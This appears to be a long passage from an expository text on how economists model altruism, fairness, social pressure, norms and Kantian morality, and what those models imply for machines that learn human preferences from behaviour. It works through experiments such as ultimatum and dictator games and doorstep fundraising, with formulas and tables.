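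A dictator who is ahead loses a dollar by giving one away but narrows the gap by two, so he prefers to give if b is above 0.5. Fehr and Schmidt assumed that 40% of people have a b of 0.6 and the rest have 0.25 or less. The 40% would give half and everyone else would give nothing, for an average gift of 20%. This average fits Fehr and Charness's figure well, but many dictators give something between nothing and half, which the formula doesn't predict. Fehr and Schmidt concede that some people's dislike of being ahead may not be linear in the size of the gap.

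Nunnari and Pozzi (2022), in *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates*, pooled 289 estimates of the two parameters from 40 articles. The weighted averages were 0.467 for α and 0.331 for b. Rearranging the formula turns each of them into an altruism weight:

λ when ahead = b / (1 − b), and λ when behind = −α / (1 + α)

For a person with the average values, an extra dollar for a stranger is worth about 49 cents when the stranger is poorer and minus 32 cents when the stranger is richer. If a learner fits a single λ to this person's behaviour, the estimate will fall somewhere in between, depending on how often the person was ahead in the recordings.

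However, the average estimates may not describe any actual person. About 40% of the α estimates were zero or negative, which would mean that people do not mind being behind or even like the other person doing better. In studies that estimated both parameters, α was larger than b only about 40% of the time, contrary to Fehr and Schmidt's assumption.

### Fair people in an unfair market

People who care about fairness can behave exactly like selfish people. Suppose a proposer offers $2 out of $10 to two responders at once. If both accept, one of them, chosen at random, gets the $2. If only one accepts, that responder gets it. In experiments with this kind of competition, proposers offer much less than in the ordinary ultimatum game, and responders reject far fewer offers.

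Fehr and Schmidt's formula can explain this without any change in what people want. With three players, it averages the gaps between a person and each of the other two. Take a responder who expects her rival to accept. If she rejects the offer, the proposer still gets $8 and the rival $2, while she gets nothing:

R(reject) = −α × (8 + 2) / 2 = −5α

If she accepts, she has an even chance of getting the money. When she gets it, she is $6 behind the proposer and $2 ahead of her rival:

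R(accept and win) = 2 − 3α − b

If she loses the draw, she is no worse off than if she had rejected the offer. If she wins, she is always better off, because b is below 1. So even with an α of 4 she accepts $2, since rejecting it would not make the outcome any fairer. In the ordinary game, with the same α, she would reject any offer below $4.44.

An analyst who watched her only in this market would find no sign that she cares about fairness. Even with the right features and a correct model of the other players, inverse reinforcement learning could not determine α, and a method biased towards simple rewards would probably set it to zero. With α at zero, the learned reward would predict her behaviour well while she had a competitor, but badly once she dealt with the proposer alone.

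### Helping someone who is already ahead

Matthew Rabin and Gary Charness suggested in 2002 that many people care about the total and about whoever has least, and mind inequality much less than Fehr and Schmidt supposed. With k for the weight on other people's interests and d for the priority of the worst off, a simple version is

R = (1 − k) × own payoff + k × (d × lowest payoff + (1 − d) × total payoff)

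The two theories often make the same predictions. Both allow a rich person to give to a poor one, since this reduces inequality and raises the lowest payoff. To distinguish between them, Charness and Rabin gave people the chance to help someone who would end up better off than they were. In one experiment, a player chose between 400 points each, and 400 for themselves with 750 for the other person. About seven in ten chose the second option, which raises the total without reducing the player's own payoff, although anyone with an α above zero should refuse it.

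They also tried a version in which helping cost the chooser 25 points. The options were 400 for each player, or 375 for the chooser and 750 for the other. About half of the players still chose the unequal option. In Fehr and Schmidt's formula, the unequal option is worth 375 − 375α to the chooser, which is less than the equal option's 400 for every α the formula allows. In Charness and Rabin's formula with k = 0.2 and d = 0.5, the equal option is worth 440 and the unequal one 450.

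Neither formula describes everybody. The three in ten who turned down a gain for the other player that would have cost them nothing behaved as Fehr and Schmidt would expect. The simple version of Charness and Rabin's formula can't explain why anyone rejects an ultimatum offer, because a rejection reduces the total and leaves the worse-off player with even less. In their full model, people can therefore also stop caring about somebody who has behaved badly.

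Nunnari and Pozzi found higher estimates of α in strategic games, where another player's decisions affect the outcome, than in choices that one person made alone. If α measured only a dislike of being behind, the estimates should not depend on the setting. A likely explanation is that responders in strategic games are also angry with the proposer, and the formula counts their anger as dislike of inequality.

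### Whether generosity is consistent

Each of these formulas assumes that people's generosity follows some stable ranking. James Andreoni and John Miller tested this assumption in 2002 with a series of dictator games in which the price of giving changed. In some games, the other player received more than a dollar for each dollar the dictator gave up, and in others less. They then checked whether the choices satisfied the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP). If someone's choices do, some reward function that rises with both players' payoffs could have produced them.

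Suppose a woman has $12 to share with a stranger, dollar for dollar. She keeps $4 and gives $8. Another day she has $9, and the stranger receives $2 for each dollar she gives. She keeps $8 and gives $1, so the stranger gets $2. On the first day she could have kept $8 and given $4, which is better for the stranger than the second day's result and no worse for her. She kept $4 and gave $8 instead, which showed that she preferred that split to the second day's result. But on the second day she could have given $4, leaving $5 for herself and $8 for the stranger, which is better for her than the first day's split and no worse for the stranger. No reward function that values both people's money can explain both choices.

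The size of such a contradiction also matters. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a common measure, the critical cost efficiency index, which is the share of each budget left after shrinking all budgets just enough to remove the contradictions. It is 1 for perfectly consistent choices and about 0.89 for the woman in the example.

About one in ten of Andreoni and Miller's 176 subjects violated the axioms, and nearly all of those violations were trivial. Some subjects followed one of three rules exactly: 23% always kept everything, 14% always made the two payoffs equal, and 6% maximised the total payoff, giving everything when the recipient would gain more than the giver lost and keeping everything when the recipient would gain less. When Andreoni and Miller assigned the other subjects to the rule that fitted them best, the shares rose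 to 47% for keeping everything, 30% for equal payoffs and 22% for maximising the total.

The linear model can represent the people who kept everything (λ = 0) and those who maximised the total (λ = 1), but not those who equalised payoffs. Because the model gives each person's dollars a constant value, the best choice is to give everything or nothing, except when the two are exactly tied. So for nearly a third of these subjects, an analyst needs a different kind of reward function, and estimating λ more precisely would not help.

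Chen and colleagues asked whether people who are consistent in one kind of choice are also consistent in others. They gave 302 supermarket customers in southern China three sets of choices, about financial risk, sharing money and food. Consistency was moderately correlated across the three tasks, most strongly between risk and sharing. In a group of 1,055 customers, however, consistency on the risk task did not correlate with consistency in the same people's meat and vegetable purchases over two years. Chen and colleagues found that supermarket choices were more random and depended on seasons and discounts.

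The study did not compare the sharing task with supermarket purchases, so it is unclear how far consistent generosity carries over into everyday life. Consistency also does not establish a motive. When dictators can also take money or leave the game without the other player knowing, many give less, which suggests that concern for the other player is only part of why they give.

### The same offer with different alternatives

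So far, the reward has depended only on who gets how much. Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2003), in *On the Nature of Fair Behavior*, tested whether this is enough. In their ultimatum games, the proposer could offer to keep 8 and give the responder 2. The only other offer the proposer could have made changed from game to game, and responders knew what it was.

| The proposer's other option | Responders who rejected 8/2 |
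|---|---|
| 5 for each | 44% |
| 2 for the proposer, 8 for the responder | 27% |
| None | 18% |
| 10 for the proposer, 0 for the responder | Under 10% |

In every row, accepting the offer gives the proposer 8 and the responder 2, and rejecting it gives both players nothing. A reward function that depends only on payoffs must therefore predict the same rejection rate in every row. In Fehr and Schmidt's formula, for example, the responder always rejects the offer if α is 0.5 and always accepts it if α is 0.2.

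Falk and colleagues explain the differences by what the responder infers about the proposer from the offer. A proposer who chose 8/2 when an equal split was available looks greedy, while one who chose it when the only alternative was to keep all 10 looks considerate. The menu matters because it carries information, as it did for the guest who stayed at home after an offer of tea or cocaine. But that guest learned something about what would happen to her if she went. The responder's payoffs are the same whatever she learns about the proposer, so she must care about the proposer's intentions themselves.

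Intentions explain only part of why responders reject offers. When the proposer had no choice, the offer could not show greed, yet 18% of responders still rejected it. *On the Nature of Fair Behaviour*, the discussion-paper version by Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher, concludes that the evidence favours models that combine intentions with concern about the distribution of payoffs.

Nunnari and Pozzi describe such a model, which economists have fitted to behaviour in several experiments. In a simplified form, the effective reward is

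R = (1 − q) × own payoff + q × other's payoff

The weight q has one value when the person is ahead and another when they are behind. Kindness from the other player raises it, and unkindness lowers it. Accepting the 8/2 offer is worth 2 + 6q. Suppose a responder's q is −0.2 when she is behind, and unkindness lowers it by a further 0.2. If the proposer had no choice, accepting is worth 0.8, so she accepts. If the proposer passed over an equal split, accepting is worth −0.4, so she rejects the offer.

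To learn q, a machine has to record the outcome, what else the other person could have done, and what had already happened between the two people. In Oliveira and colleagues' onion-sharing game, for example, a reward function defined only on the current state of the kitchen would miss the effect of having just received help. The machine may also need to record where the money came from, because Fehr and Charness review evidence that people judge an unequal split differently when it reflects merit than when it reflects luck.

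Adding these features does not fully solve the problem, because kindness also depends on beliefs. If the proposer wrongly thought that 8/2 was the only possible split, the responder has no reason to be angry, but she may still reject the offer if she does not know about the mistake. Modelling intentions requires psychological game theory, in which rewards depend on what players believe about each other's plans. This theory is much harder to apply, which is largely why Fehr and Schmidt left intentions out of their formula.

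### Whether people keep the same type

A learned reward is useful only if it still describes the person next month and in other situations. Adrian Bruhin, Ernst Fehr and Daniel Schunk examined this in a 2019 study. They had students make a long series of choices about money for themselves and another player, then repeat them about three months later. They fitted a model with separate weights for being ahead, being behind, kindness and unkindness, and identified groups of people from the data.

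Three groups were enough to describe most of the behaviour. *Meta-Analysis of Inequality Aversion Estimates*, an earlier version of Nunnari and Pozzi's 2022 study, reports one set of the results. When they were behind, 40.5% of the students valued a dollar for the other player positively, with a q of about 0.16. Another 47.4% valued it only slightly, with a q of 0.07. The remaining 12.1% had a q of −0.44, low enough to reject $2 out of $10 even from a proposer who had no choice. The average q of about 0.04 looks almost selfish, even though some students would pay to help someone richer and others would pay to reduce that person's earnings.

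The same three types appeared in both sessions, and a student's type helped predict what they did in other games, such as trust games. Estimating separate weights for every student improved the predictions only slightly. The types are useful for machines that learn from a few choices, because assigning someone to one of three types takes far less evidence than estimating four weights from scratch.

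The preference types found among students may not carry over to the general population. *Social Preferences Across Subject Pools* (Epper, Senn and Fehr, 2024) compared students with a representative sample of the general population and found fundamentally different distributions of preferences. The general population included distinct selfish, altruistic and inequality-averse groups, but no inequality-averse group emerged among the students. A machine that used only the student types would misclassify many older or less educated users.

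Estimates of a person's preferences predict behaviour less well across situations than over time. When the same people play several games, a person's α or b from one game often predicts little about what they do in the next, even though the averages fit well. Chen and colleagues cite several studies that found only moderate or weak correlations between measures of social preferences in different settings. One of them, by Matteo Galizzi and Daniel Navarro-Martinez, found that people's choices in laboratory games explained little of how they helped others outside the laboratory.

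Some of this instability may come from the models. If a formula counts anger at a greedy proposer as dislike of inequality, the person's α will seem to change in a game without a proposer, even if the person has not changed. The fair-minded responder in the market would seem to have changed in the same way. Better models could remove such false changes. But Bruhin and colleagues' model already included kindness and unkindness, and they tested it mainly on anonymous choices about small sums. Until somebody shows that such types also predict how people treat colleagues, neighbours or customers, a machine that has learned a user's generosity from one setting should give that estimate little weight in another.

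## Giving because of social pressure, image or custom

A person's generosity may vary between settings because they sometimes give in situations they would have avoided if they could. Someone who gives a colleague $5 for a sponsored run may take the back stairs a week later to avoid another collection. A learner that observes only the $5 donation will overestimate how much they care about the charity. Including an altruism weight in the reward function does not prevent this mistake, because the weight will reflect whatever made them give, including social pressure.

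At least five motives can lie behind a gift:

- Altruism: the giver wants the recipient to be better off, whoever provides the money.
- Warm glow: the giver enjoys giving, whatever the gift achieves.
- Social pressure: the giver dislikes refusing someone who is asking, and gives to escape that discomfort.
- Image concern: the giver wants other people, or their own conscience, to see them as generous.
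- Norm compliance: the giver does what their community considers appropriate in that situation.

To separate altruism from warm glow, an experimenter can move a dollar from the giver to the recipient before the giver decides. A pure altruist then gives exactly a dollar less, since they want the same final result, but someone who enjoys giving has less reason to cut the gift. Most studies find that gifts fall by less than a dollar, so pure altruism rarely explains all giving. Announcing a request in advance separates warm glow from social pressure, because people who enjoy giving will make sure they are there and people who dread refusing will stay away. If others can see them staying away, they still avoid having to refuse but do not protect their image. Keeping the whole occasion secret removes concern for what others think, but a person who has internalised the norm will still follow it.

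### A flyer on the doorknob

In *Testing for Altruism and Social Pressure in Charitable Giving*, DellaVigna, List and Malmendier (2012) used advance notice to find out how many donors would rather have avoided the fundraiser. Between April and October 2008, their solicitors visited 7,668 households in wealthy towns around Chicago. They collected either for a well-known local children's hospital or for an out-of-state hurricane research centre that few residents had heard of.

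Solicitors visited some households without warning. A second group found a flyer on the doorknob the day before, giving the hour of the visit. A third group found the same flyer with a box to tick if they did not want to be disturbed, and solicitors skipped the houses that ticked it. If people give because they like to, more of them should answer the door after getting a flyer, and the box should make no difference. If they give under pressure, fewer should answer after getting a flyer, and fewer still when it lets them opt out.

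| | No flyer | Flyer | Flyer with opt-out box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened the door | 41% | 37% | 32% |
| Gave to the children's hospital | 7.2% | 7.0% | 5.2% |
| Gave to the hurricane centre | 4.5% | 4.6% | 2.7% |

These figures control for differences between solicitors, dates and places. About one household in ten ticked the box. The fall in giving came almost entirely from gifts of $10 or less, which dropped by about half. The plain flyer left giving unchanged, probably because it led some reluctant donors to avoid the door and some willing ones to answer it.

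The evidence on opening the door is stronger than the evidence on giving. The fall in giving with the opt-out box is statistically significant at the usual 5% level for the two charities together, but not for either one separately. In the unadjusted figures, giving to the hospital was higher with the box, at 7.9% against 6.8%. DellaVigna and colleagues had good reason to adjust the figures, because they did not run every version in every period and people gave less as the financial crisis deepened that autumn.

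There are other possible explanations. The flyer might have made the charities look disreputable, but then large gifts should have fallen too. People might also like the charity but dislike talking to strangers. DellaVigna and colleagues reply that such people could have given by post or online, and only one household out of 7,668 did. This reply is more convincing for large gifts than for small ones, since few people would post a cheque for $5.

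### What a $5 gift costs the giver

DellaVigna and colleagues also estimated what a visit does to people's welfare in dollars. In simplified form, a visit changes the welfare of someone who opens the door and gives g dollars by

−g + a × log((Γ + g) / Γ) − S × max(10 − g, 0)

The first term is the money. The second is the satisfaction of giving, from altruism or warm glow. It increases with a, and each extra dollar given adds less to it. The last is social pressure, which lowers the person's utility by S for every dollar by which the gift falls short of $10. DellaVigna and colleagues chose $10 because it was the median gift.

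To put a dollar value on avoidance, they had to measure how strongly money affects whether people come to the door. They sent surveyors to about 11,900 other households, varied the payment and the length of the survey, and announced some of the visits with flyers. Their best estimates for the hospital put Γ at 10.6 and the cost of refusing outright at $3.75, which makes S about 0.375. Refusing the hurricane centre cost only $1.44. About three quarters of people got no satisfaction from giving to either charity. Without social pressure, the model's squared error was more than four times as large.

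Suppose a woman gives the hospital $5. In this model, she gives up to the point where another dollar of giving is worth exactly a dollar to her:

a / (10.6 + 5) + 0.375 = 1, so a = 9.75

Without social pressure, the first dollar given would have been worth only 9.75 / 10.6, or 92 cents, to her, so she would have given nothing. Her $5 gift brings her $3.77 of satisfaction but also $1.88 of discomfort for not giving the full $10, so the visit leaves her about $3.11 worse off, including the $5 she gave. She gives because refusing would have left her $3.75 worse off.

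Suppose a learner fits the same formula without the pressure term. To account for the gift, it sets a / 15.6 equal to 1, so its estimate of a is 15.6 instead of 9.75. It then estimates that she got $6.03 of satisfaction and that the visit left her $1.03 better off. An assistant that relied on these estimates would tell fundraisers when she was at home, and each visit would leave her $3.11 worse off.

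If she reads the flyer, her chance of opening the door falls by about 12 percentage points, according to the estimates, whereas the learner would predict a rise of 4 points. This difference reveals the learner's mistake, but it can't be seen in a record of donations alone. Such a record also omits the harm to the people who lose most, those with no interest in the charity. They refuse to give and suffer discomfort equivalent to the full $3.75, but the record shows only a donation of zero.

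For the hospital campaign as a whole, about three quarters of donors would have given something without any pressure, but only about half were glad of the visit. The others would have preferred to give less or not to meet the solicitor. On average, the campaign reduced the welfare of each household it contacted by $1.10 and raised 72 cents per household, or 24 cents after the solicitors' wages. With the opt-out box, the estimated welfare loss was about half as large, and the charity raised at least as much after costs.

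These figures assume that the decision to avoid the solicitor is the better guide to what people want. But someone may be reluctant to give when reading a flyer and sincerely glad to give once they are talking to the solicitor. DellaVigna and colleagues acknowledge that, in such a case, they measure the preferences the person has when reading the flyer. The data do not show that these preferences are truer than the ones the person has when talking to the solicitor.

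### Paying to leave unnoticed

In the laboratory, experimenters can offer people a way out of giving and charge for it. Dana, Cain and Dawes (2006), in *What you don't know won't hurt me*, asked students to divide $10 with an anonymous stranger in an ordinary dictator game. After the dictators had decided, but before the strangers heard about the game, the experimenters unexpectedly offered the dictators $9 to leave. If a dictator accepted, the stranger would get nothing and never learn about the game.

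Twenty of the 61 dictators took the $9 and left. No altruism weight λ can explain this choice, because leaving is worth 9, while staying and keeping everything is worth 10 whatever λ is. Someone who cared about the stranger could also have stayed, kept $9 and given $1. A Boltzmann learner that models only payoffs would have to treat the choices of a third of the dictators as mistakes.

The people who left included 17 of the 43 who had just decided to give something. Dana and colleagues explain this by the dictator's wish to meet the stranger's expectations. With m for the gift, e for the gift she thinks the stranger expects, and κ for how much she minds falling short, her effective reward is

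R = 10 − m − κ × |e − m|

Suppose she thinks the stranger expects $5. If κ is above 1, she gives $5 and keeps $5, so she would much rather leave with $9. If κ is between 0.2 and 1, she keeps the whole $10 but feels bad enough about it to prefer leaving with $9 and no guilt. The formula therefore explains why some people who had kept everything also left.

To test this explanation, Dana and colleagues ran a version in which the stranger would never hear about the game and would receive any gift as an unexplained extra payment for an earlier task. Only 1 of 24 dictators paid to leave, compared with 9 of 21 in the ordinary version run alongside it. This counts against the idea that people left simply because the experimenters had offered them the chance, or because they disliked having to choose.

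However, expectations do not explain all the giving. Thirteen of the 24 dictators in the secret version gave something, although the stranger could expect nothing. In the ordinary game, 26 of the 61 gave money and stayed. By the formula, anyone who gave more than $1 only to meet expectations would have left. At least some of these people probably cared about the stranger or enjoyed giving.

Lazear, Malmendier and Weber (2006), in *Sorting in Experiments with Application to Social Preferences*, found a larger effect. When people had to play a dictator game, 74% shared, but fewer than a third did when they could avoid playing. The results of a compulsory game are therefore weak evidence of how much the same people would give if they could choose whether to play.

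Dana and colleagues describe a field experiment by Samuel Gaertner that shows how avoidance can mislead an observer about who cares most. A Black caller posing as a stranded driver told white strangers that he had dialled a wrong number with his last coin, and asked them to phone a tow truck for him. Liberals were more likely than conservatives to help once he had asked, but also more likely to hang up before he could. Gaertner concluded that liberals were more worried about seeming racist. A learner given only the calls in which he made his request would infer that liberals cared more about the driver.

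### Choosing not to know

People can also avoid learning facts that would oblige them to be generous. In an experiment from Dana, Weber and Kuang's *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (2007), a dictator chose between taking $6 and taking $5. In the basic version, the dictator knew that the other person would get $1 if the dictator took $6, and $5 if the dictator took $5. About three quarters took the $5.

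In another version, the dictator did not know which choice was better for the other person. The other person's payoffs were equally likely to be the ones above or swapped, in which case taking $6 was better for both. Dictators could find out for free by clicking a button, but 44% did not. When the two people's interests conflicted, fewer than four in ten dictators took the $5.

In the linear model, a dictator takes the $5 in the basic version if 5 + 5λ > 6 + λ, or λ > 0.25. Anyone with such a λ should also click the button, because in half the cases the information would lead them to a choice they prefer. Since about three quarters of people had a λ above 0.25 in the basic version, at least that many should have clicked. A learner would infer that people are generous if it trained only on the basic version, but fairly selfish if it trained on the version with the button.

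Larson and Capra (2009), in a comment also called *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, confirmed the original finding. They controlled for alternative explanations and used a double-blind procedure, so the experimenters could not tell who had done what. This makes it less likely that people failed to click out of laziness, or that they clicked only to please the experimenters.

Outside the laboratory, people often help each other stay ignorant. *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* points out that a biased belief is much easier to keep when everyone around you shares it. If nobody in an office asks where the cheap uniforms come from, an observer cannot tell whether the staff are indifferent to factory conditions or would rather not find out about them.

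### When taking is allowed

John List and Nicholas Bardsley independently changed the dictator game so that dictators could take money from the other player as well as give it. According to *Smile, Dictator, You're on Camera* (2017), both found that this option significantly reduced what people gave.

Suppose a woman gives $2 when she can only give, but neither gives nor takes when she can also take. No fixed ranking of payoffs allows both choices, because she could have given $2 or nothing both times. She violates the contraction axiom, the same consistency condition that the dinner guest violated by leaving the last apple. *Moral Costs and Rational Choice Theory* tested this axiom with more than 325 dictators and found that their sharing violated it. The paper proposes that people judge their choices against a moral reference point, which can shift with the options.

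In *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, Krupka and Weber attribute such shifts to changes in what people consider appropriate. To measure a norm, they described a dictator's possible actions to a separate group of people and asked how socially appropriate each one was. Respondents earned money if their rating matched the most common one, which rewarded them for reporting what they thought others considered appropriate instead of their own opinion.

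They then modelled a dictator's effective reward as

R = value of own money + γ × appropriateness of the action

In an invented example, people rate actions from −1 to 1. When a dictator can only give, they rate keeping all $10 at −0.8 and an equal split at 0.9. A dictator whose respect for norms has weight γ splits the money equally if 5 + 0.9γ is more than 10 − 0.8γ, which means γ must be above about 2.9. When the dictator could also take the other player's money, keeping just the $10 looks better, and its rating rises to −0.1. An equal split now requires a γ above 5. Someone with a γ of 4 gives half in the first game and nothing in the second, although neither their greed nor their respect for norms has changed.

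Krupka and Weber found that such ratings and monetary payoffs together predicted how behaviour changed across several versions of the dictator game, including versions that other researchers had already run. The weights on norms and money were fairly constant between experiments. A learner that knows the local norm could therefore apply one estimate of γ in many situations, which is a considerable advantage over models in which a person's altruism seems to change with each new game.

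Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton (2014), in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, collected ratings of appropriateness separately from dictators, recipients and people with no stake in the game, and found them stable across the three groups. This suggests that people do not simply rate as appropriate whatever suits them. But the ratings do not show why anyone complies with the norm. A person may follow it because others are watching or because she agrees with it, and she may agree with it because it helps the recipient. In that last case, γ partly measures altruism.

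### Whether the laboratory exaggerates

Critics argue that subjects in economics experiments are more generous because they know a researcher will read the results, and that people outside the laboratory are more selfish. *Smile, Dictator, You're on Camera* cites earlier work in which dictators gave less when the procedure was more anonymous. Todd Cherry and colleagues ran an anonymous experiment with high stakes, in which dictators divided money they had earned, and 97% kept everything.

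The 97% cannot be attributed entirely to scrutiny, because people who have earned their money may reasonably think they have a better claim to it and might keep it even in front of an audience. The size of the effect also varies with the design. In Dana, Cain and Dawes's experiment, the average gift fell from $2.67 to $1.79 when the stranger could not find out about the game, but with so few dictators the difference was not statistically significant.

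Scrutiny is also common outside the laboratory. The households near Chicago did not know they were in an experiment, but they had to refuse a solicitor face to face, which may be harder than refusing an anonymous stranger. So a program that learned how generous a user is from what she gave to office collections in front of colleagues should not assume that she wants it to give at the same rate from her bank account when no one is watching.

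### One question or a list of prices

If behaviour is such an unreliable guide, an analyst could ask people directly how much they would sacrifice for a good cause, but their answers also depend on how they are asked. *Eliciting Moral Preferences under Image Concerns* (Bénabou, Falk and colleagues, 2024) compares two common methods. In direct elicitation, the person answers a single question, such as whether they would give up $10 to fund a treatment. With a price list, the person says yes or no to many prices, and the experimenter picks one at random and carries out that decision.

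Concern for image inflates generosity under both methods. Bénabou and colleagues predict a larger effect under the single question when people care little about their image or few others can see, and a larger effect under the price list when people care a great deal about their image. An earlier version of their paper, *Eliciting Moral Preferences* (2022), reports this reversal in an experiment with donations that save lives.

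A simplified example shows how a reversal can happen. Suppose some people would privately pay at most $2 for the treatment, others would pay at most $8, and everyone wants to be seen as an $8 person. If observers assume that anyone who refuses is a $2 person, an $8 person will accept a single price of up to $8 plus the value they place on the better image. The single question therefore inflates generosity even when image matters little.

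Now suppose the prices on the list are spread evenly from $0 to $20. A $2 person who claims a limit of $8 has a 30% chance of drawing a price between $2 and $8, and would then overpay by $3 on average, so the expected loss is 90 cents. If a better image is worth only 50 cents, the claim is not worth making, so an $8 person can be honest and still stand out. If a better image is worth $5, a $2 person would make the claim. To stand out, an $8 person then has to claim a limit of about $16, which would cost a $2 person an expected $5 to imitate.

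| Value of a better image | Highest price an $8 person accepts in a single question | Limit an $8 person states on a price list |
|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | $8.50 | $8 |
| $5 | $13 | About $16 |

The person's private limit is $8 under both methods. On the list, they risk fairly little money by stating a high limit, because they will probably not have to pay that much. This also suggests some caution about people who say they would pay any price to save a life. They may hold life sacred, or they may have found a way to appear to without spending much.

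An analyst can reduce the bias by keeping answers private, though people may still want to look good to themselves. Using both methods at several levels of visibility would be better, because the differences in results show how much image matters, while a single method gives a precise-looking number without showing how inflated it is.

### Rules with no obvious purpose

Unlike norms of giving, many norms help no one, including many about what people wear, how they greet each other and which fork they use. In *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018) call these "silly rules", which have no discernible direct effect on anyone's welfare, and contrast them with important rules, such as those against theft or violence. They suggest that machines may need to represent silly rules explicitly to fit into human communities.

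If every man at a bank wears a tie, the simplest explanation for a learner without a concept of rules is that these men like ties. It may then lay out a tie for one of them on Saturday morning, or recommend ties to a man who has just moved to a company where nobody wears them. A learner that has noticed how uncomfortable ties are might make the opposite mistake and advise a man at the bank to leave his at home on a Monday, which would get him into trouble.

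An observer can tell whether someone is following a rule or doing what he likes in much the same way as with gifts. A man who wears a tie because of a rule takes it off on the train home and may frown at a colleague who arrives without one, whereas a man who likes ties wears them at weekends and doesn't care what his colleagues wear. Disapproval is especially informative because people rarely disapprove of someone for not sharing their tastes.

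Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that silly rules can benefit a community by making its system of rules more robust, because they help members judge whether the system is working. People obey important rules partly because they expect others to enforce them. But an important rule, such as the one against theft, may be broken so rarely that nobody knows whether their neighbours would still enforce it. Silly rules come up every day, so people often see someone break one and can find out whether others respond.

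Suppose a newcomer thinks a community is equally likely to enforce its rules or to have given up on them. If it enforces them, members object to 90% of violations. If it has given up, they object to 30%. Seeing members object to a single theft raises her confidence that the community enforces its rules from 50% to 75%. If she also sees five breaches of the dress code and members object to four of them, her confidence rises to about 97%. This works only if people who enforce the dress code also tend to enforce the rule against theft. If a bank's managers insist on ties but overlook fraud, a newcomer who sees them enforce the dress code could wrongly infer that they also act against fraud.

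Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the idea in simulations. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020) summarises their result, which was that groups were better able to keep their members when something shook confidence in the enforcement of important rules, provided the groups had silly rules that imposed a small enough burden. The burden matters because members have to follow and enforce the silly rules too. The 2020 paper extended the simulations to agents that learn by trial and error, and found that silly rules helped them develop stable habits of following and enforcing rules. Both results come from simulated agents, so they show that silly rules can support a community, but not that any particular human custom does.

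A machine also has to learn rules it has never met before. *Reading the Room* (2026) tests this in language models with 48 norms that are unlikely to appear in their training data. Some are arbitrary requirements, such as writing more than 400 words, which a debating community enforces although the model was never instructed to follow them. A model that comes to follow such a norm must have learned it from the community's reactions, but it may not understand that it is a norm. It could write long answers because it has inferred that everyone present enjoys reading them, and the difference would show only when it moved to a community with another rule.

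## Acting on a rule rather than for an outcome

Some people keep a promise to someone who has died, even though nobody else knows about it and breaking it would hurt no one. They act on a duty that applies to the act itself. Social pressure and concern for their image don't explain the choice, and neither does an altruism weight, because no living person gains from it. Such a duty may hold whatever the result, although people often care about results too. Acting on it is one form of what Sen called commitment. To learn the rule a person is following, a machine has to work out which acts the rule covers and what, if anything, would lead the person to break it.

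### What if everyone did the same?

One common moral rule is to do what you would want everyone to do. Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, turned a version of this rule into a formula:

u = (1 − κ) × π(x, y) + κ × π(x, x)

Here π(x, y) is what a person gets for themselves when they do x and the other person does y. The second term, π(x, x), is what they would get if the other person also did x. The degree of morality, κ, sets how much this imagined result counts. A person with κ = 0 is selfish, while a person with κ = 1 does whatever would work out best if everyone did it, regardless of what others actually do. Alger and Weibull link the κ = 1 case to Immanuel Kant's principle that people should act only on rules they could want everyone to follow.

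The prisoner's dilemma shows how such a person differs from an altruist. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Both get R if they cooperate and P if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets T (the temptation payoff) and the cooperator gets S. Let R = 3, S = 0 and P = 1, and suppose a player is sure that her opponent will defect. If her κ is 0.4, her two options are worth

cooperate: 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, and defect: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 1 = 1

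She cooperates whatever the value of T, because T does not appear in her calculation. An altruist who gives the opponent's payoff a weight of λ = 0.3 gets 0.3 × T from cooperating and 1.3 from defecting. At T = 5, cooperating is worth 1.5, so he cooperates. At T = 3.5, it is worth only 1.05, so he defects. His choice changes with T because he cooperates for the sake of what the defector gains.

Varying T therefore separates these two players, but not every altruist from every Kantian. An altruist with a λ of 0.6 cooperates at both values of T. An analyst can identify him by lowering R, the reward for mutual cooperation. R makes no difference to him because he expects the opponent to defect, but it matters to the Kantian because she imagines both players cooperating.

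| Player | T = 5, R = 3 | T = 3.5, R = 3 | T = 3.5, R = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kantian, κ = 0.4 | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects |
| Altruist, λ = 0.3 | Cooperates | Defects | Defects |
| Altruist, λ = 0.6 | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates |

These results assume that each player must choose one action with certainty. If the Kantian could randomise, T would also affect her choice. At T = 5 she would do slightly better by her own standard if she cooperated 75% of the time, because if both players followed that rule, one of them would sometimes collect the temptation payoff.

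Kantians are not always kinder than selfish people. Alger and Weibull give an example suggested by the economist Ariel Rubinstein, retold here as two people meeting at a narrow bridge. The one who goes first gets 2 and the one who waits gets 1, but if both go or both wait, they get nothing. In one country, everybody always goes first. A selfish visitor gives way, because 1 is better than nothing, and the local gets 2. A visitor with a κ of 1 tosses a coin, because if everyone always waited, nobody would cross. The local then gets only 1 on average, which is worse than meeting the selfish visitor.

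### Estimates for people and language models

Van Leeuwen and Alger (2023), in *Estimating Social Preferences and Kantian Morality in Strategic Interactions*, estimated κ from the choices of 136 people at a Dutch university. They couldn't use dictator games because these don't distinguish altruism from Kantian morality, as van Leeuwen and Alger (2021) had shown in an earlier draft. When each player is equally likely to be the dictator and the recipient gets m dollars for each dollar given, an altruist gives everything if λ is above 1/m, and a Kantian does so if κ is above 1/m. A dictator with a λ of 0.4 and one with a κ of 0.4 therefore behave identically, whatever the value of m.

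Van Leeuwen and Alger used 18 games in which one player moves first and the other responds. Each subject decided what to do in both roles and said what they expected others to do. In one of the trust games, the first player can invest or stay out. If she stays out, both players get 30 points. If she invests, the second player can return part of the gain, leaving each of them with R points, or keep it all, leaving her with 10 and himself with 90.

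Suppose she expects him to keep the money. If she cares only about how much each of them ends up with, the size of R should not affect whether she invests, because she doesn't expect either of them to get it. A Kantian who would return the money herself also considers what would happen if he did the same. If her κ is 0.25 and she doesn't mind ending up with less than he does, she invests when R is 70 but not when it is 50. An analyst who didn't know what she expected could instead conclude that she invested at 70 because she thought he would return the money.

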